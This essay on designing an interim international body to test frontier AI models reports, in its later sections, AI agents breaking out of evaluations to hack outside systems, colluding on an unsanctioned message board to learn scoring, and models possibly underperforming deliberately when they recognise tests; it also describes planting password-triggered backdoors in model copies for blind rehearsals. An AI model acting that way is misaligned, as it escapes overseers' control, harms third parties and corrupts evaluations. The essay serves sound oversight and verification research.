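Governments have not signed an agreement on AI testing, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed drafts describe what inspectors would do once an agreement is in force, but include much less about who would hire and prepare them.

### What the proposals say about the interim

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. A Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips and monitor training. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council above it, and either could veto its decisions. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need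 written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

Within 120 days of entry into force, each state would have to move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. This would cover any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The registers would need staff to check them, and hiring might be slow. The chemical weapons commission filled only about half of its new posts in more than five months.

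Scher and colleagues sketch three stages that lead up to the agreement. In the last, the United States and China would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing. They also list steps that could begin now, including hotlines, pilot projects that use satellite data, and work with China on standards for evaluating models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Neither the stages nor the list includes a joint interim body.

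A slow start would also weaken the limit itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if ratification took two years, developers could then do with 10²⁴ operations what took 9 × 10²⁴ at signing.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would examine any model above a computing threshold, and governments would have to pause its development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. This proposal has no interim body either, but it needs one less because the institutes already exist. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to start the groundwork now, with security audits of developers, identity checks on cloud computing customers, and mandatory incident reporting.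 They also note that an institute may get close access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. Joint work could address this difficulty early.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a new organization with a temporary task, but it would start work when the limits take effect. The organization would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

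*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It covers three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both trust. Shih, Song and colleagues expect practical arrangements to need more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies. An interim body would be well suited to that work.

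Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI. If they are right on both points, much of the remaining work is for each country to check whether the other is complying, and practising these checks beforehand would help.

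### An illustration: the first two years

The design below is hypothetical. Its numbers serve only to make it concrete, and a real negotiation would change many of them.

On the first day, a group of governments adopts a founding resolution. They have no treaty to sign, so they follow the example of the Chicago Interim Agreement of 1944, which did not depend on another treaty and let governments join by sending a notice. The resolution gives the body legal personality, as the test-ban commission's does. It also states that the body may test AI models, run test sites and publish results, because an interim body has only the powers its founders write down. The body cannot order a test or declare that anyone has broken a rule. Its term is three years, as under the Chicago agreement, and a two-thirds majority can renew it, so no single government can close it by refusing to renew.

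In the first six months the body hires 60 people, most of them testers on loan from national institutes. The testers immediately start work on models that anyone can download, because they would lose their skills if they waited. The chemical weapons commission, by contrast, saved money by hiring its inspectors late.

The staff could work for the body or for their own governments, and AMC Insights (2026) describes both arrangements. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The OPCW instead employs about 100 international inspectors. The illustration uses international staff because most members could not afford teams of their own. Any member may still send an observer to any test, so a government that distrusts the staff can watch them work.

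The body expands once it has access agreements with five companies from at least three countries. Members then release a reserve budget and the staff grows to 150. Like the chemical weapons commission's trigger, this is a simple count, so no single holdout can block it. However, the body might expand without an agreement with any Chinese company. To avoid a rush, the body chooses candidates for the extra posts in advance.

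Work on secure test sites has to begin in the first months. The chemical weapons laboratory opened two and a half years late, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that some AI agreements would first need major investment in infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in testing another country's model: ensuring that the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making sure the tests work.

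For the first two, the body installs its own locked computers inside the company's data centre. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never leave the building. A monitoring station similarly uses authenticated equipment on the host's land. Before each test, software calculates a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Some Nvidia chips can also be set to run only code that both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so the site needs guards and cameras too.

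The body itself owns a second site, in a country without a leading AI company. Staff use it to test downloadable models and prepare blind tests.

The body, the company and the government of the country where the computers are all sign each access agreement. The government is included because it could otherwise seize the equipment or stop the results from leaving the country. An exchange of letters is enough to start work, as it was for many monitoring stations. The agreement covers every new model the company releases during the body's term. As in the chemical weapons commission, the company may reject an individual tester in advance but not a whole nationality. The company may also withhold unrelated secrets, as a host may under the test-ban treaty, but the body's report lists everything the company refused to show.

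The rehearsal begins after a year, when a company volunteers an older model. A preparation team makes 120 copies and hides a fault in half of them. One copy might do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password, while another might pass on private data when a certain name appears. Two teams at separate sites examine the copies in random order, without knowing how many are faulty. The design combines the planted evidence of the Jordan exercise with the scoring of the chemical laboratories' proficiency tests. Another group plays an uncooperative company and tries to delay the work.

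Unlike the test-ban commission's field exercises, an AI body's trials would be easy to repeat, because copying a model takes almost no effort.

Members spend the last six months agreeing on rules for publishing, before there are real results to dispute. Every member receives the scores, logs and error rates at the same time, as signatories in Vienna do with monitoring data. The company has 14 days to point out mistakes and trade secrets, but it cannot block publication. The public version names the model, which the latest joint exercise of the existing AI network did not do. It omits anything that would help someone build a weapon, though experts from every member can read those passages at the test site. The body reports its measurements and leaves any response to governments.

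### Five checks on credibility

Governments can check the body's error rates, the blind tests behind them, the agreement between its teams, the distribution of its results, and what it said in advance about its blind spots. They can do this even if they never agree on whether the staff are trustworthy.

If one team finds 54 of the 60 faulty copies and wrongly reports a fault in 3 of the 60 clean ones, its estimated detection rate is 90 per cent and its estimated false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 80 to 95 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate from 2 to 14 per cent. Even a team that found all 60 faults might miss nearly 5 per cent of faults over many more trials.

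Now suppose that such teams test 1,000 models, of which 20 really exceed some agreed limit:

| Rule for reporting a violation | Violations found, out of 20 | Innocent models accused, out of 980 | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team reports it | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both of two teams report it | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |
| Either of two teams reports it | Nearly 20 | 96 | 17% |

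A single team would be right about most models, but almost three in four of its accusations would be false because compliant models far outnumber violating ones. Requiring two teams to agree removes most of the false accusations but adds about two missed violations. A sensible body would run a third test when the teams disagree.

The table applies only if the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both teams use the same questions and the same AI model to grade the answers, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right. Each team should therefore choose its own methods. Using different methods can cause confusion in an ordinary test, as it did in the network's first joint exercise, but when the faults are planted the correct answer is known, so members can see which method works better.

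The faults have to vary, though, because sixty copies with the same hidden password are closer to one trial than to sixty. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise during training, so the measured detection rate is probably higher than the rate for real faults.

Equal access is simple to check, because every member knows which files it received and when. It matters because it lets outsiders repeat the analysis, as NORSAR did with the seismic data from 2020. The test of candour is whether the body published its limits before a dispute began. By that standard the CTBTO did well on its 500-tonne level, though it was slow to disclose the two small tremors.

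### Preparing for a rule nobody has agreed on

Without a treaty text, the staff might spend years preparing for the wrong task. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement and stress how much AI could add to a state's power.

Useful preparation has sometimes begun before a treaty's text was agreed. The seismic network GSETT-3 gave the test-ban commission its first software, and Canada flew over Hungary before the Open Skies talks opened. For AI, test sites, access agreements and measured error rates would be useful under almost any rule. Some of the subjects an agreement would cover can probably be guessed too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges the United States and China to share their ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. The United Nations' *Verification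 of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can already verify some things, or will soon be able to, such as the amount of computing power and who uses it.

The US-China talks of September 2026 could give an interim body a more modest task. The proposed alert system would cover AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and officials would need to agree on what counts as an incident and how to investigate one. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes technical subgroups that include company representatives, with a joint review after each incident.

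This reply works for methods, staff and buildings, but not for thresholds and final procedures, which depend on the rule. It also doesn't answer Dodge and Hochberg's argument, although a body that tests only volunteers would not itself limit any country's AI.

### Companies hold the models

The test-ban commission makes its agreements with governments, which control their own territory, but companies control the AI models. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) say the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organizations can write rules. A company could sign an access agreement one year and leave the next if a competitor was catching up.

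Some companies seem willing to help. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to the reviews in which METR criticized them that October. The body needs no permission to test models that anyone can download.

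So the reply works only for downloadable models and for companies that volunteer. The model that worries other governments most might be one that a company uses internally and never releases. Only the company's own government could require access to such a model, and the testing body couldn't force that government to do so.

### Secrets and selective access

A rival could use a test visit to steal a model or learn how it works. The Straits Times report on the September talks mentions accusations of AI theft, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that any US-China discussion of AI safety will be vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security.

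Using locked computers at the company's own site would address much of this concern. The draft by Scher and colleagues also bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility. These measures should be enough when staff only question a model and record its answers, but they are not enough when staff examine the weights, since a hostile state might defeat the chips' protection. An American company would be very unlikely to let a Chinese tester do that work, or a Chinese company an American tester. Test results can also reveal to a rival that a task is possible, by showing that a model can do it.

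Better protection for secrets also makes it easier for a company to hide things from testers. A company that controls access can submit a harmless model and withhold a dangerous one. Even Kazakhstan, a friendly host, refused soil samples.

The fingerprint helps because the company cannot replace the model between tests unnoticed. The body could also buy access anonymously, as an ordinary customer, and compare the answers with those of the tested copy. A large difference would suggest that the company had submitted a different model from the one it sells, although extra filters on the public version might also explain it. A published list of refusals at least shows readers where to be suspicious.

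None of this can show that a company has no other model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a much more intrusive solution, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the companies and can read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. That would make it much harder to hide a model. The article presents this as feasible if governments have enough political will, but it would take far more political will than a voluntary programme can count on, so a testing body that relies on consent still could not rule out hidden models.

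### A clean result that reassures too much

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a single number. The title refers to the difficulty that inspectors can hardly show that no test took place, even though they can show that one did.

Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a poor score is more informative than a good one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. However, a poor score is informative only if the model performs as well as it can, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.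 The hidden-password copies in the rehearsal would show how often the testers notice such deliberate failure.

The body could refuse to issue passes and instead report that it found no fault of a certain kind, and that its teams had found nine in ten such faults when someone planted them. Such a report would be honest, but the body could not control how others used it. China's ambassador treated the CTBTO's first statement of February 2026 as clearing his country, even though the statement gave a detection limit. A company's marketing department would probably treat the body's report as a pass in the same way.

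The reply therefore only partly succeeds. People would have good reason to believe the body when it found a fault, because the company and other testers could reproduce it. They should give less weight to a test that found no fault, and how much less depends on error rates that few of them will read.

### Tests that cause harm

The incidents of 2026 showed that an AI system can act on the world while it is being tested, a problem that seismic monitoring does not have. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was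 scored.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google did too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

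These companies know their models better than any international body would, yet they failed to contain them. A new body with borrowed staff could easily do worse. If a model from one country attacked a hospital in another during an official test, that might end the project.

Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, count such breakouts among the reasons for independent oversight. Companies will keep running dangerous tests whether or not an international body exists, and outsiders learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from METR, an independent investigator. But this is a clearer reason to investigate companies' tests than to run additional ones.

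The body would need to run its own tests at a physically isolated site, with no cable or wireless link to the internet. Before the first real test, a separate team should try to get a signal out of the site. Staff would also need a way to stop everything quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

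The founding documents should also specify who pays for damage. The chemical weapons commission's staff had immunity, but it did not cover car accidents. An AI body needs a similar exception to immunity for damage that a tested model does to other people's systems, and a reserve fund to compensate them.

With these precautions, the body could probably run most tests safely, including the rehearsal. The tests would be less realistic, because an agent cut off from the internet cannot show everything it would do there and may be more likely to notice that it is being tested. The body should accept this limitation for its first two years and not run tests on the open internet.
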